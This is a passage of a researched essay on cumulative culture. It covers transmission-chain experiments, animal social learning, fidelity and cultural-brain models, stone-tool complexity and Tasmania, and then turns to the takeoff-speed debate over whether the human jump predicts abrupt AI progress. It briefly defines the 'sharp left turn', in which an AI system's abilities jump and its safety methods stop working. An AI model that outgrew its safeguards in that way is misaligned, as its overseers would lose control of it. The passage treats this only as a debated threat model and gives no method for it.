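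Edmiston, Derex and Lupyan (2018), in *Cumulative improvements in iterated problem solving*, ran 42 chains of four players and gave each player 25 minutes. Later players received the recipes for everything their predecessor had made, but had to remake the items before using them. Second players made on average 3.3 more tools than first players, and the third and fourth improved further, but by less. Remaking the inherited tools took an average of 8.2 minutes, about a third of the session.

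The players then searched for tools that nobody in their chain had found, and their inheritance gave no measurable help. Later players needed as many guesses per new tool as first players did, and players with larger inheritances found new tools no faster, at about one every 5.6 minutes. The experiment could have missed a saving of a few guesses per tool. Still, the chain appears to have been an improvement loop without recursive improvement, because each player started further ahead than the last but was no better at finding new tools.

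Keeping up that rate was still an achievement, because the search gets harder as items accumulate. Ten items allow 1,000 combinations, nearly five times as many as six. Players coped by using everyday knowledge. For example, those who had just made an axe soon tried it on a tree. Much of their search skill came from outside the chain, as it does when a language model draws on its training to propose a change.

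A later study of 570 students included a comparison with people working alone. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, compared chains of four people, groups of two or four who worked at the same time, people who worked alone for one 50-minute session, and people who worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days. People in the last condition had as much time as a whole chain and began each session with their own list of recipes.

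People working alone scored higher than everyone else. After 100 minutes, they led the chains by an average of 285 points (95% interval 147 to 423), in a game where average scores were in the hundreds. Practice explains much of the difference. By the last session, people working alone needed only 3.2 minutes to remake their old tools, even though they had more of them, and spent the other 87% of the session looking for new ones. The fourth person in a chain needed 8.7 minutes to remake the chain's earlier tools, which left 65% of the session to look for new ones. People in chains also never learned which combinations their predecessors had tried without success.

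Derex and colleagues doubt that this is the right comparison for human culture. The people working alone had four times as much experience of the game as anyone in a chain, and outside a laboratory nobody can keep working for several lifetimes. Culture exists partly to get around that limit. Working alone also has a drawback, since people in the single long session tried about 16% fewer combinations in the second half than in the first.

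An AI improvement loop is in some ways more like the person who keeps returning to the game. A change to the weights or the agent scaffold carries over to the next trial, and the loop can log every failed change and doesn't get bored. A model that begins each session by reading a file of notes is closer to the chain, because it has to get back to where the last session ended.

In the chains, the share of a session spent catching up grew from 20% after one generation to 35% after three. Theoretical models predict that progress can stall once people spend all their time learning what earlier generations knew. The growing time spent catching up probably explains some of the decline in gains that Edmiston and colleagues saw, and a loop that copies its gains exactly would avoid that part of the decline.

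Searching in parallel led to a different problem, duplicated work. In groups of four, only 34% of the combinations a player tried were new to the group, compared with 39% for the fourth person in a chain, because group members were all working on the same problem at once. Sharing less can help. In an earlier version of the game, which Derex and Brand describe in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales*, six people who worked in pairs and changed partners did better than six who could always see one another's discoveries. Separate pairs may be more likely to keep trying different things.

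### Choosing whom to copy

In a simple chain, each person has to learn from whoever came before, good or bad. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Bill Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues tested what happens when people can choose whom to learn from. The study involved 3,450 people in 20 populations that each ran for 12 generations.

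The participants saw six images that had a hidden order. They could compare two at a time, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. The fewer comparisons someone needed to sort all six, the more they earned. The first generation worked alone, and later participants could learn from up to three people in the previous generation. In only half of the populations, participants saw how well those people had scored before choosing whom to learn from. Each population with visible scores had a counterpart without them that started from the same first generation, so early luck could not explain differences between the two.

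Two methods became common. One, selection sort, is a fixed list of 15 comparisons that always works and is easy to describe and remember. The other, gnome sort, moves an image along by comparing it with its neighbours until a comparison produces no swap, then returns to where that sweep began. It usually needs fewer comparisons, sometimes only five, but each step depends on the result of the one before, so people found it hard to learn and explain. Only 20 of the 150 people in the first generations used it.

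Selection sort came to dominate nine of the ten populations in which scores were hidden. Gnome sort came to dominate eight of the ten in which scores were visible, and more than half of the participants used it by the last two generations. Average performance in the last four generations was 0.51 out of a maximum of 1 with visible scores and 0.43 with hidden scores, compared with 0.33 for people working alone.

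Gnome sort spread even though copying it often failed. About 65% of people who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers. In a simplified case where each learner watches one person and a third of learners pick up the method, it survives without new discoveries only if each user attracts about three learners. Because learners could see scores, more of them chose to learn from people who used gnome sort, which made up for the failures.

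Thompson and colleagues also had people work alone for 52 trials, the same total as four generations. These people did worse than the populations that could see scores but better than those that couldn't. In the totem game, people working alone for equal time had beaten the chains. Whether inheriting work is better than carrying on alone seems to depend partly on whether learners can tell which earlier work was good. The visible scores provided that check. Without them, people copied what was easy to copy, and the better method mostly disappeared.

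How people pass something on can matter as much as whom they learn from. Derex and Brand describe an experiment by Thomas Morgan and colleagues in which participants learned for five minutes to strike sharp flakes from a stone and then practised for 20. Some saw only finished flakes, some watched a person make them, and others had a teacher who could guide their hands, gesture or talk. Those who were taught made more usable flakes, faster and with less waste, than those who only watched, and spoken teaching worked best. Similar experiments with other stone tools have not consistently found this benefit. Teaching probably matters more for harder skills.

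### Tasks on which chains can succeed

Researchers choose these tasks so that improvement is possible. Derex and Brand advise picking one that nobody can solve in a few trials but that a chain can realistically improve on within a short experiment, and running pilots to find the right difficulty. This is sensible for comparing conditions, such as visible and hidden scores, but it means that a rising curve is partly a result of the choice of task. The experiments can't show what share of real problems copying and small changes would solve.

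Many of the tasks also start from a working solution that needs only adjustment, such as a wheel that rolls or a plane that flies. Derex and Brand distinguish this from innovation, in which people create a new kind of tool, and suspect that the two call on different abilities. The totem game comes closer to innovation because one discovery makes others possible. But its designers fixed all 142 possible discoveries in advance, so players could not invent anything else.

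In the wheel, totem and sorting tasks, participants quickly received an accurate score. Outside the laboratory, people often have to work out what counts as success. In Derex and Brand's example, someone deciding whose canoe to copy might look for the fastest, the one that carries the most people or the one that lasts longest. The builder of a new canoe won't know for years how long it lasts. If it breaks up after five years, the builder has to work out which of many choices caused the failure, and others may already have copied the canoe.

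Learning a job over months is more like the canoe than the wheel, because the effects of a mistake can take months to appear. A new accounts clerk who antagonises a supplier may see no effect until the supplier refuses a favour half a year later. An improvement loop for such an ability would need either very long trials or a quick score that predicts the slow result. These experiments offer no evidence about how well copying and selection would work in either case, since none of them delayed the score or made it misleading.

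### Children, apes and bees

Researchers have also compared species to learn what an animal needs before its gains can accumulate at all. In 2012 Dean, Laland and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The box had three levels, each harder than the last and with a better reward, and part of the solution to one level helped with the next. For example, the first level required sliding a panel, and the second required sliding a panel and pressing a button.

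Children, chimpanzees and capuchins all managed the first level, but most of the chimpanzees and capuchins got stuck after that, according to Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)*. The children did much better at the higher levels. They told one another what to do, imitated one another and shared their stickers, which the researchers did not see in the other species. Chimpanzee mothers took food from their young instead of teaching them.

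The researchers concluded that these social behaviours make cumulative learning possible. The psychologist Robert Kurzban objected that the evidence was mainly correlational, and suggested testing children who weren't allowed to speak. The primatologist Frans de Waal pointed out that stickers are easier to share than food, and that it is much harder to prove an animal lacks an ability than to prove it has one. The children also did several helpful things at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the apes lacked one crucial ability or many.

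In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared children aged about two and a half with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but much better on tasks that required learning from others, communicating or following intentions. This suggests that the human advantage begins with social skills rather than with greater general intelligence, although having human testers may have helped the children.

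More recent experiments show that other animals can learn things from each other that they don't work out alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) taught some chimpanzees a skill that the animals had failed to discover, and others then learned it socially. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports a similar result with a two-step puzzle box. In earlier bee experiments, some untrained bees solved the task without help, so copying might only have saved time. The new box was meant to be too hard for a bee to solve alone.

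Not every skill spreads this way. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn*, four chimpanzees at a sanctuary did not learn to make and use sharp stone flakes under any of six social learning conditions, including full demonstrations by people. Four animals are too few to settle what chimpanzees in general can do.

In the chimpanzee and bumblebee experiments, people taught the first animals a new skill, and the others preserved it. Like the meerkats' egg-eating, this is not cumulative culture unless a later animal improves on the skill. Derex and colleagues cite evidence of some form of cumulative culture in pigeons, from an experiment in which researchers replaced group members one after another, as they do in experiments with people. Laland considers New Caledonian crows the most persuasive case in the wild. The crows cut leaves into insect-catching tools of three designs,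 and the areas where they use each design overlap in a way that suggests they developed one design from another.

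## Models and the prehistoric record of cumulative culture

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that humans owe their success as a species more to knowledge accumulated over generations than to individual reasoning. In one of his examples, a party of 27 Americans under Lieutenant Isaac Strain set out across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854 to look for a canal route. They were experienced frontiersmen, but they ignored the advice of the Cuna, who lived there. When their fishhook broke, they could not make hooks, spears or canoes like the Cuna's, and they fell ill from eating poisonous plants and animals. Six died before a British team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest.

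Henrich adds that people often don't know why their inherited methods work. Traditional maize recipes in the Americas include wood ash, which releases the vitamin niacin and so prevents pellagra, a serious deficiency disease. When researchers asked people why they used ash, the people said it was just their custom.

The expedition shows that capable adults could not quickly work out what the Cuna knew. It doesn't show how the Cuna learned it, and many individuals may have worked out much of it by reasoning. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a larger role. He argues that people evolved to think about causes, so they could devise traps and weapons within a lifetime, while their prey could respond only by slow evolution. The Lyon group that repeated the wheel experiment also thinks that people improve tools largely by reasoning about how physical things work. Other researchers think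 that a general intelligence, which apes share to some degree, came first and that culture built on it.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that people both reason and copy, but they disagree about whether limits on reasoning or on copying held our ancestors back. If it was copying, a modest improvement in copying should have had large effects.

### How long a copied skill lasts

Suppose that one person teaches a skill to one other, who teaches the next, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. On average, the chain breaks at attempt number

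1 / (1 − p)

This gives 10 attempts if copying succeeds 90% of the time, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Raising the success rate from 90% to 95% doubles how long a skill lasts, but raising it from 50% to 55% only extends it from 2 attempts to 2.2.

Skills with many steps are harder to pass on. If a skill has 20 steps and learners get each one right 99% of the time, they get the whole skill right 82% of the time, and the chain of learners breaks after about five and a half attempts on average. Extra pupils help. If a teacher has three pupils who each succeed 90% of the time, independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000.

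The formula describes how long a single skill lasts, not how many skills a group can pass on, so it doesn't show that culture must take off suddenly once copying is good enough. Suppose a group invents one skill every five generations. If each skill lasts ten generations, the group has about two at any time, and if each lasts twenty, it has about four. The number of skills grows in proportion to how long they last, without a sudden jump.

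A jump requires a further assumption, such as that existing skills help people create new ones. Suppose a group starts with 100 skills and in each generation creates 7 new ones for every 100 it has. At 90% fidelity, it also loses 10 of every 100, so its stock shrinks by 3% per generation, to about 5 skills after a hundred generations. Raising fidelity to 95% halves the loss and turns the decline into 2% growth per generation, which gives the group more than 700 skills after a hundred generations. In practice, growth would slow once nobody had time to learn everything.

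Lewis and Laland simulated the accumulation of cultural traits in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012). Their simulated population could invent a trait, modify one, combine two or lose one. How accurately traits were passed on had the most influence on whether they built up. Combining traits mattered less, modifying them less still, and inventing entirely new ones hardly at all.

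The simulation supports Henrich's emphasis on copying, but Lewis and Laland set the copying fidelity themselves, so their results can't explain why humans came to copy so well. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) uses a separate model to address that question. In that model, rough copying can evolve even when learning by oneself is demanding and rare, whereas accurate copying requires stricter conditions. This could explain why many animals learn from one another but few, if any, build on what they learn as humans do.

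### The cultural brain model

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, let brains and copying evolve together. Henrich was one of the authors. They assume that a larger brain costs more to feed and is harder to give birth to, that it can hold more useful knowledge, and that knowledge helps its owner survive and have offspring. In their simulation, the chance of dying before reproducing is

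(b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where b is brain size, a is knowledge, which can't exceed b, and λ is how much knowledge helps survival in that environment. An empty brain of size 50 gives a 25% chance of dying. If the same brain is full and λ is 1, the chance falls to about 9%. A larger brain is therefore worth having only if there is something to put in it.

The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals, all with small brains and no knowledge. They learn only by themselves, and how much they learn depends on their brain size. Mutations can make some of their descendants copy, first from a parent and later from other adults. What a copier learns depends on the teacher's knowledge multiplied by fidelity, defined here as the share an average learner picks up. Learners vary around that average, so a few end up knowing more than their teachers by luck. If the next generation copies those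 few, the lucky gains can accumulate even though the average learner picks up less than the teacher knows.

Knowledge also lets a group support more members, which gives learners more people to choose from. Copying then becomes more useful, and evolution favours larger brains and a longer youth for learning. Each of these changes increases the benefit of the others. The researchers counted a simulated species as having cumulative culture if an average member had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone.

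The simulations ran for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years, and most combinations of settings produced species whose members learned mainly on their own. Cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 0.85, provided the simulation began with individuals who already copied. In the more realistic case, where individuals began by learning alone, fidelity had to be close to 1.

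The main obstacle is that copying is useless when nobody knows anything worth copying. The ancestors have to be good enough at learning alone to build up some knowledge, but if they are too good at it, copying offers little advantage. Knowledge must also bring enough benefit in their environment to outweigh the drawbacks of a large brain, but it must have only a small effect on who has the most offspring. When the effect was strong, the simulated populations quickly evolved large brains for learning alone, lost the variation they needed to switch to copying, and often died out.

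Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions somewhat disfavor copying, so the required fidelity may be too high. How narrow the conditions look also depends on the range of settings they tried. Some of their simulated results fit data from real primates. The correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among simulated species that mainly copied, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in primates. The fit was poor for brain size and length of youth, with a correlation of 0.17 in the simulation and 0.61 in primates, although the two measures of youth were not quite the same.

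Rival theories predict some of these correlations too. Some attribute large brains to the demands of group life, such as forming alliances and deceiving rivals. In a model by González-Forero and Gardner that tracks the energy brains need, human-like brains evolved when 60% of the challenges were ecological, 30% were cooperative and 10% came from competition between groups. The cultural brain model shows that a single set of forces could leave most species with little culture and push one into runaway accumulation. Archaeological evidence is needed to determine whether and when our ancestors took that path.

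### When tools became too complex to reinvent

Stone tools are the only technology whose record covers the whole period, because wood, hide and plant fibre usually rot. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date when toolmaking became too complex for one person to reinvent. They counted the different steps in each method, such as striking with a hard hammer, turning the core (the stone that flakes are struck from) or grinding an edge. According to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*, the sample covered 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

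Paige's (2022) doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, describes in detail several comparisons used to judge how many steps are possible without cumulative culture. Chimpanzees in the Congo take up to six steps to make brush-tipped sticks for catching termites. In an experiment by Moore and Perston, someone struck flakes from stones at randomly chosen points, with no plan for the final shape. This produced objects that resembled handaxes and other designed tools, and the longest sequence had five steps.

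ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that toolmaking took 1 to 6 steps from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, which was within the range of the comparisons. It took 4 to 7 steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 afterwards. A 2.6-million-year-old flake from Ethiopia took three steps, while Scientific American reports that a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19.

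Some later methods required planning many blows ahead. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* describes the Levallois technique, in which a toolmaker shapes a core by removing a series of flakes, then frees a finished tool with one last blow. In the same broad period, people also fixed stone blades to handles with adhesives, some of which needed careful heating.

If the 600,000-year date is right, accumulation in stone tools was slow or absent for 2.7 million of the 3.3 million years on record. The later period was rapid only by comparison. The number of steps rose from 7 to 18 in 600,000 years, an average of one extra step every 55,000 years, or roughly every 2,000 generations. That would look sudden to someone comparing only the beginning and the end, but it was too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

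The number of steps in a method is a crude measure of complexity, since a long recipe can be easier than a short one. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* instead counts a method's levels of nested subtasks. It reports four levels for Oldowan, the earliest widespread way of striking flakes, and six for the late form of the Acheulean handaxe tradition. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* also finds more nesting in Acheulean toolmaking than in Oldowan, and less in chimpanzee tool use. By both measures, methods became more complex, but neither shows when people began to depend on copying them.

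That date is also disputed. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* examines the argument that early toolmaking was so dangerous and time-consuming that toolmakers must have copied their methods, and finds it weak for both Oldowan and early Acheulean tools. But simple stone tools don't rule out accumulated knowledge of other kinds. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, accepts the evidence for 600,000 years ago but lists regular production of bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago and use of fire by 780,000 years ago. Key thinks culture and biology were shaping each other well over two million years ago.

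### How little the dates rest on

Paige's thesis used a similar but slightly smaller collection of 56 toolmaking sequences but reached an earlier date. It concluded that by about 1.8 million years ago, toolmaking had become too complex to do without cumulative culture, or at least complex enough to favour its evolution. The evidence was a seven-step method from that time, one step longer than the chimpanzees' termite brush. The later paper required tools to be significantly more complex than the comparisons. The estimated start of human cumulative culture therefore shifts by 1.2 million years depending on whether one extra step counts.

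Only 12 of the 56 sequences were more than about 770,000 years old. The early record therefore has one sequence for every 210,000 years, compared with one for every 17,500 years since. An early group could have developed a ten-step method, kept it for 50,000 years and lost it without the method appearing in such a sample. Larger samples also tend to include more extreme cases, so the longest known method would probably come from the later period even if toolmaking had not changed.

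Paige tested how much this matters. A statistical model that assumed a single speed-up put it between 40,000 and 740,000 years ago, with 90% probability. When Paige simulated errors in the dates and step counts, the range stretched back to 2.7 million years ago, with a gap in the middle. When he also thinned out the recent sites until they were as sparse as the old ones, the range ran from the present to 3.39 million years ago, almost the entire record. The past million years remained the most likely period, but the data could not exclude any other.

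The increase in complexity is better established than its date. The median method had 5 steps before 770,000 years ago and 10 between then and the end of the last ice age. A larger sample doesn't by itself raise a median, but some of the difference could still come from the way archaeologists work. They often treat everything in one layer of soil as one group's technology, although the layer may have built up over many generations. They also use terms differently from one another, and *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* suggests that this accounts for some of the apparent variation in prepared cores between sites.

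The thesis also found little difference between Neanderthals and modern humans. Before the end of the last ice age, the median sequence had 10.5 steps for Neanderthals and their close relatives (6 sequences) and 10 for modern humans (11 sequences). With so few sequences, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference. The result is still evidence against the idea that a late mutation in our species started the accumulation, and it suggests that the common ancestor of both species already had much of the necessary ability.

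### Tasmania and the size of the group

People can also lose skills they once had. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had roughly 4,000 inhabitants and one of the simplest toolkits known. Excavations show that earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, but had largely stopped doing both by about 3,500 years ago.

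Henrich argued in 2004 that the population had become too small to maintain its harder skills. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a population of N. Most fall short, and the most common result is worse than the teacher's by an amount α. Results also vary, by an amount β, so a few learners do better than the teacher. The average skill then changes in each generation by

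−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A larger population has more chances to produce an exceptional learner, whom everyone in the next generation can copy. For a skill with α eight times β, the population must exceed about 1,670 to keep the skill from declining. If better teaching halves α, about 31 people are enough. Fidelity and population size can thus substitute for each other in the model, but at a very unequal rate, since doubling the population adds only 0.69β.

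Krist Vaesen and three colleagues rejected this explanation in 2016, arguing that the model assumes people can find and learn from the best practitioner in the whole population, while hunter-gatherers often learn mainly from their parents. If each learner has only one possible teacher, N in the formula is effectively 1, and population size no longer matters. They also argued that estimates of prehistoric populations are too poor to test the idea, and that comparisons of hunter-gatherer toolkits often find no link with population size. Muthukrishna and colleagues, by contrast, treat a link between group size and toolkit complexity as established.

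Part of the disagreement is about how to measure population size. Henrich's account concerns how many people are in contact and can learn from one another, which a headcount may not capture. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that larger or partly connected groups accumulate more in laboratory experiments. But experimenters decide who can see whose work, whereas nobody knows how many people a young person could have learned from in Tasmania 5,000 years ago.

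The Tasmanian losses also have other possible explanations. Some archaeologists think people used bone points to make warm clothing during the ice age and needed them less as the climate warmed. The bone tools also disappeared thousands of years after the island was isolated, a delay that the model allows but doesn't predict. The losses are good evidence that a population can stop using complex skills, but weak evidence that its small size was the cause.

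The Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland suffered a better-documented loss. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and the survivors could not work out how to make these tools themselves. They went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills again.

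## What human history can and cannot say about AI

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, yet people now build nuclear power stations while chimpanzees still use sticks to fish for termites. Some researchers take this as evidence that a small change to a mind can have enormous effects, and they expect something similar to happen with AI.

The argument from human evolution has four premises. First, humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees do. Second, the biological difference is small, because a few million years leave time for only a limited number of useful mutations. Third, that small difference caused the gap in power. Fourth, AI systems are enough like brains for small changes to have similar effects on them. If all four premises are true, an improvement loop that tries thousands of small changes might one day find one that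 closes many capability gaps at once.

In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Natural selection could not have added separate machinery for each of these fields, so Yudkowsky concluded that some modest addition to an ape's brain must help in many fields at once.

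The premise about causes is the weakest. AI Impacts doubts that humans succeed mainly through better individual brains, and suggests that innovations such as language made groups more intelligent. Henrich's account of culture also gives individual brains a smaller role. A weaker version of the premise still holds, because something in human biology lets people build on one another's knowledge in a way that chimpanzees don't. In that version, the small change mattered because it affected how a species learns, and its largest effects took hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

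### What natural selection favoured

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, objected mainly to the comparison with AI. For most of their history, apes gained little from being better at technology, science or teaching, so natural selection did little to improve these abilities. An individual who passes on knowledge may help the whole group but have few extra children. Selection also can't favour a trait just because distant descendants will need it. When circumstances changed and these abilities became more useful, they could improve quickly because easy improvements remained that selection had never favoured.

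AI developers try to make their systems more useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow fairly smoothly, with each powerful system preceded by a slightly worse one. His version of slow progress is still very fast. He predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period, whereas doubling takes about 23 years at 3% annual growth. In his scenario, an improvement loop could close many gaps quickly if it did so in a series of steps.

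Christiano added a point about how much anyone can learn from a single case. Let s be the probability, judged without looking at human history, that a shift in what selection favours would produce a sudden jump even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. Observing the human jump can then multiply the odds that intelligence is jumpy by nature by at most

1 / s

Someone who starts 20% confident that it is jumpy and sets s at 50% can become at most 33% confident. If s is 10%, the limit is 71%. Much of the later debate is in effect about the size of s.

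Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. He argued that showing that evolution differs from AI development doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth, and that Christiano had not derived the shape of the AI curve from the human one. Yudkowsky accepted that the curve would look somewhat different when developers aim for generality. He thought that systems such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had a shallow breadth that no animal had ever had. But he argued that if a small step from an ape's brain leads to a much more general mind, that step exists regardless of what natural selection favoured.

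*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar argument using a landscape in which height represents intelligence. Evolution moves across it in small steps, so a sudden change in height means the landscape has cliffs. A search that always heads for higher ground should encounter more cliffs than one that wanders. A reader replied that evolution may have wandered over flat ground until recently and then quickly climbed a slope rather than a cliff. The slow growth in the complexity of stone tools fits a slope better, although tools are an indirect measure of what brains could do.

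### Whether developers could miss something as large

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two questions. The first was whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, where "simple" meant changes that moderately strong selection for culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years. Ngo gave a 50% probability that they would, which would support Christiano's view that culture would have been easy to evolve but natural selection had not favoured it. The second was whether AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems, and Ngo gave a 30% probability that they will. He described both figures as very rough.

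Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. He gave 40% to the idea that culture isn't much use to a species until its other mental abilities are good, for instance because animals that copy poorly soon lose whatever any of them learns. He gave 45% to the idea that culture would help but selection doesn't directly favour it. For example, language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and listeners need a reason to trust what they hear. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for animals with weaker minds to evolve.

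If AI agents need other abilities before they can acquire or benefit from culture, even careful developers could see sudden progress. For example, a permanent memory may not help an agent much if it can't tell which of its experiences matter. Once the agent's judgement is good enough, the same memory could become valuable within one or two model releases.

Ngo's doubts about developers came partly from the history of AI. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks, the field dismissed neural networks, which now dominate it. Ngo also doubted that someone who had watched chimpanzees, but knew of no species with culture, would have predicted how much culture could do for them. Cheap computing power could make such an oversight matter more. If an idea multiplies what developers get from each chip, they will see a larger jump if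 they discover it late, when they have many more chips.

Developers may also select for something other than what they want. Ngo thought developers might train AI systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* doubts that anyone will have a true measure of intelligence to select for, because researchers have mostly used narrow substitutes for one.

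One reader calculated from Ngo's two figures that Christiano's reply has an 85% chance of failing (1 − 0.5 × 0.3), if it needs a yes to both questions and the answers are independent. The reader then asked why Ngo had become only slightly more confident in very sudden progress. Ngo answered that the essay rebutted a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim, and that at each level people become less sure they are arguing about the right thing.

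Rohin Shah thought that Ngo's questions missed Christiano's point. Simple changes to apes must have existed, since humans evolved. Shah also thought it didn't matter whether people search more cleverly than evolution does. If developers searched just as blindly but always kept the more useful AI system, he would still expect usefulness to rise continuously. He compared the case of evolution to a physics student who one day needs abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because of all the mathematics that physics requires. The student's algebra skill would appear to jump suddenly on a graph because the student had been studying something else.

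Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting progress about as abrupt as it was for humans, while Shah expected much smoother progress, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. They agree that, for AI, it matters whether developers are selecting for the ability in question. Shah said he would find sudden progress more believable if someone showed that developers are not.

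Learning a job over months is a plausible candidate for a sudden catch-up. A test that opens a fresh session for every task gives no credit for lessons from earlier tasks. If developers choose changes by such tests, lasting learning is useful but unrewarded, much as culture was in apes. But developers also have a reason to improve it, because customers notice when an agent repeats last month's mistake. The case for a sudden catch-up is strongest for abilities that developers have hardly tried to improve, and it weakens with each year of direct but unsuccessful effort.

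### A billion updates per lifetime

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) proposed a cause for the human jump and estimated its size. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many fields and the methods that kept it safe stop working.

Pope argues that culture accounts for the human jump without any sudden improvement in brains. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years. An animal's learning is lost when it dies, while natural selection makes a single small change to the species' mix of genes each generation. Culture lets people pass on some of what they have learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, that is equivalent to about 120,000 updates per generation. Pope therefore concluded that culture advances roughly 100,000 times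 faster than genes.

Pope argued that AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, whereas evolution in effect trains millions of brains from scratch and deletes them. Developers do start each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If every model gets ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only 11% as much as the newest. Reusing the earlier models' training perfectly would help a little, but far less than culture helped humans.

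The figure of 100,000 depends on treating one brain update and one evolutionary step as equal amounts of progress, but they are very different. A brain update may slightly strengthen the memory of a familiar path, and a thousand children who learn to walk add nothing to their culture. An evolutionary step reflects births and deaths across a whole population, and genes also built the learning process that makes brain updates useful. Pope thought the comparison probably understates culture, because brains learn more from each update than evolution does from each generation, but there is no common unit for checking this.

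The archaeological record is a rough test of Pope's ratio, which implies that one generation of culture should achieve as much as two million years of genetic change. Yet even in its faster period, stone toolmaking gained only about one step every 2,000 generations. Early humans may have kept far less than one part in 10,000 of what they learned, or kept mostly what their parents had already known. Culture would only match genes if the share they kept fell to one part in 1.2 billion, so Pope's basic point holds even if the ratio is far off. But the ratio then describes what culture can do once it works well, and doesn't explain why culture took so long to reach that point.

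Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the historical account itself in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals pass information to their young without genes, through imitation, hormones in the womb, inherited microbes and structures such as beaver dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another animal make the same one. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys have a large capacity to learn by imitation. If any species could have benefited hugely from passing on more, it is odd that so many species with the means to do so did not.

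Kulveit suggests that what people passed on may have mattered more than how much. In a fanciful example, repeating exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that makes an ancestor 50% fitter. A species could have ample capacity to pass on 128 bits and still lack the right ones. Symbolic language might be a real case, because it makes many other discoveries possible. If so, an AI system could improve suddenly by finding the right thing to pass on, even if its developers wasted very little. Kulveit claims only that nobody knows enough to rule out this account of human history.

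Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepted more of Pope's history but rejected his conclusion in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Pope had named two ways AI progress could still speed up greatly: AI systems could do AI research, or they could seek out new training data that gives them useful skills. Mowshowitz compared the first to people working out how to train other people, and the second to people creating lessons for their children. Pope credits these same processes with the jump in human abilities. Mowshowitz also did not see why an AI case would need a ratio of billions to one for history to be relevant.

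Mowshowitz also asked readers to imagine that civilisation had developed over millions of years through small, steady gains. Anyone who would then expect steadier AI progress must accept that the actual, faster history is some evidence for sudden progress. This follows from the rules of probability. Pope replied that the imagined history is close to impossible, because rapid progress must follow once a species can keep what its members learn. In the earlier formula, Pope sets s near 100%, so the human jump provides almost no evidence. If Kulveit is right that the cause remains unclear, s should be well below 100%, and the jump remains modest evidence that intelligence can improve abruptly.

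### What agents lose at the end of a session

Training may waste little, but AI systems lose what they learn in use. Kulveit makes this point about GPT-4, a language model from 2023. What a system learns in a session is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it, much as an animal's learning, in Pope's account, is lost when the animal dies.

In some respects, less is lost when a model's session ends than when an animal dies. The model's weights hold much of what people have written, so a new session starts with far more inherited knowledge than a young chimpanzee has. Developers can also record sessions and train later models on them.

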